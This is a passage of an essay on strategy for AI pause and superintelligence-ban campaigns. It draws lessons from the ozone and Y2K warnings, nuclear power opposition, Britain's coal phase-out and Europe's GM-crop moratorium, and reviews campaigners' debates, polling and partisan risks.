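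Campaigners accused of crying wolf can reasonably reply that a warning that prompts action will look false afterward. Governments phased out CFCs, and the worst forecasts of ozone loss never came true. Programmers spent years repairing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong on January 1, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Scientists could show that the ozone warning had been right, because they measured chlorine in the upper air falling after the phase-out. The year 2000 warning is harder to judge, since countries that had done much less repair work also had few serious failures.

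People who called for an AI pause in 2023 cannot yet credit a pause with preventing catastrophe, because companies kept building. If governments did adopt a ban, nobody would be able to measure the disaster it had prevented, and pressure to lift it would grow with each year that passed without one. The road-salting experiment suggests giving probabilities instead of a single year, and naming earlier signs that people can check, although "a 20 percent chance by 2029" would be a weak slogan.

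### Nuclear power and the risk of opposing a remedy

Many environmental groups that wanted to end fossil fuel use also opposed nuclear power, which emits almost no carbon dioxide. In The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress*, a former activist who was arrested in campaigns against coal and tar sands says they were misinformed about the risks of nuclear energy. The writer thinks society has missed some of the best chances to improve health and limit warming because of organized resistance to new technology. Germany, for example, closed its reactors while still burning coal.

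Protest is only part of the reason Western countries build so few reactors. Two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had steady political support, but they started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. In *The climate movement really does*, Karpf also defends environmentalists' suspicion of companies that promise to solve the problem if governments drop their regulations. He calls it "a weary distrust, born from experience." AI campaigners have heard similar promises and have similar grounds to doubt them.

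A movement makes this mistake when it opposes a whole category of technology that includes part of the remedy. The climate movement's warning also holds for AI, most strongly for data centers, the most popular target. A moratorium on data centers would repeat the mistake, because researchers use the same buildings to look for drugs and to test ways of controlling AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would avoid it, since specialized medical models and existing chatbots could continue. Campaigns that urge safety researchers to quit AI companies carry a related risk, because if the companies continue without them, fewer people inside will know how to spot a dangerous model.

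### Cheap substitutes

Coal supplied about 40 percent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after the last coal plant closed in September 2024. A carbon tax made coal expensive while gas and wind replaced it, and almost no household noticed. Low prices also partly protected American solar power from politics. Solar panels and batteries made up most of the new generating capacity in 2025, even though Congress cut their tax credits that year.

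This lesson mostly doesn't hold for AI, because specialized systems are no cheaper than general ones and would not reassure a government that fears falling behind a rival. While climate campaigners kept up the pressure, solar power got cheaper every year, which made coal easier to abandon. A ban on AI instead becomes harder to enforce the longer campaigners wait, because the computing power needed to build a forbidden system falls each year.

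### A check from genetically modified crops

AI campaigners would be in a poor position if only a visible disaster or a cheap substitute could stop an industry with customers and lobbyists. Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops is a useful test of this, because companies expected large profits from the crops, which had caused no disaster. Harrison studied this case for 70 to 80 hours and surveyed six historians, so the findings deserve more weight than those from Harrison's much shorter case studies.

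In the early 1990s few Europeans had an opinion about GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Events that had little to do with the crops triggered this rise. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Campaigners were already organized, and newspapers began describing GM food as a threat. By the spring of 1999 all the major British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. That June, five governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new GM crop until 2004. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points.

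Harrison found no protests against biotechnology in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, so the modest turnout at AI protests does not prove that they will fail. The biotechnology industry was also rich. Monsanto, the leading company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. In 2023 Harrison judged that AI companies were lobbying less than biotechnology companies had, but Leading the Future's $125 million has since made that comparison out of date.

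Other parts of the campaign against GM food are harder to repeat. GM food was slightly cheaper to produce but offered shoppers almost nothing, and supermarkets could switch to ordinary soy. But AI users would notice if their tools disappeared. European rules also let a minority of governments hold up approvals for everyone, and Green parties had joined the governments of France and Germany. American campaigners have no such veto in Congress, though town councils can refuse data centers, and enough refusals could slow the industry.

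Europe's moratorium also did little to stop GM farming outside Europe. American farmers now plant more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with about 0.1 million in the European Union, which still imports GM soy for animal feed. Europeans who did not want to eat GM food got most of what they wanted, but a European ban on superintelligence would hardly protect Europeans if an American or Chinese company built it. The GM case shows that a small movement can beat a profitable industry without a disaster, but only in the region where it campaigns.

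### Should AI campaigners copy the climate movement?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to copy the climate movement. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel recommended its methods, which he described as "panic, lobbying, and outrage," according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, instead draws the lesson that campaigners should never let an industry set the terms of debate. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that AI safety groups have produced a great many technical papers but have hardly tried to reach the public.

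Social Change Lab favors a broad movement but does not think one exists yet. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, it lists what successful movements have had, including a shared grievance, a galvanizing event and a recognized leader. AI campaigners had none of these when the article came out. They have since gained an event, the attack on Hugging Face, and a leader, Senator Sanders, but neither has led to large street protests. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the group's report on AI, told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Screenwriters, people who live near data centers and researchers who fear extinction have not agreed on a shared goal for AI.

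Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance between AI safety campaigners and other opponents of AI to bring in passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gives the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. Leicht predicts that people worried about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies would settle the details of any pause, because they have larger lobbies than people worried about extinction. He expects the result to be a domestic law that punishes technology companies and leaves an international treaty for later. He would instead start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build up independent auditing and use the auditors' findings to design narrower laws.

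*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers that people call for a pause because they think measures like these are inadequate. It also rejects Leicht's comparison of a pause to trading a good hand of cards for a new one, arguing that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the hand. In his reply, Leicht concedes that he did not develop this part of his argument well, but he doubts that the AI companies and their financing would survive a long halt.

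The later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly fits Leicht's predictions. As he expected, its pause is domestic and would begin before any treaty. But he also expected politicians to stop warning of catastrophe and talk about jobs instead, whereas the Act puts the risk of catastrophe first.

Polls offer some support both to people who want a pause on AI and to those who prefer a milder demand. De Simone says a pause is broadly popular, and in a 2023 American survey 51 percent supported a pause on AI research while 25 percent opposed one. In the same survey, 70 percent supported regulation and 21 percent opposed it. Transformer cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that 72 percent of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 percent two years earlier. These polls don't measure how much people care about the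 issue. In another 2023 survey, fewer than 1 in 200 Americans named AI as the most important political issue. Harrison points out that Medicare and Social Security scored just as low, even though voters care about them and would make that clear to any politician who tried to cut them.

De Simone most wants to avoid the partisan divide that formed over climate change in the United States. By early 2020, 78 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress. A law that only one party supports can disappear when the other wins, as the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits did, and a ban on superintelligence would have to outlast many elections. So far, AI has not divided the parties in this way. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the data center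 bill, but the members of Congress named on the main bills, Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Casar, are all on the left.
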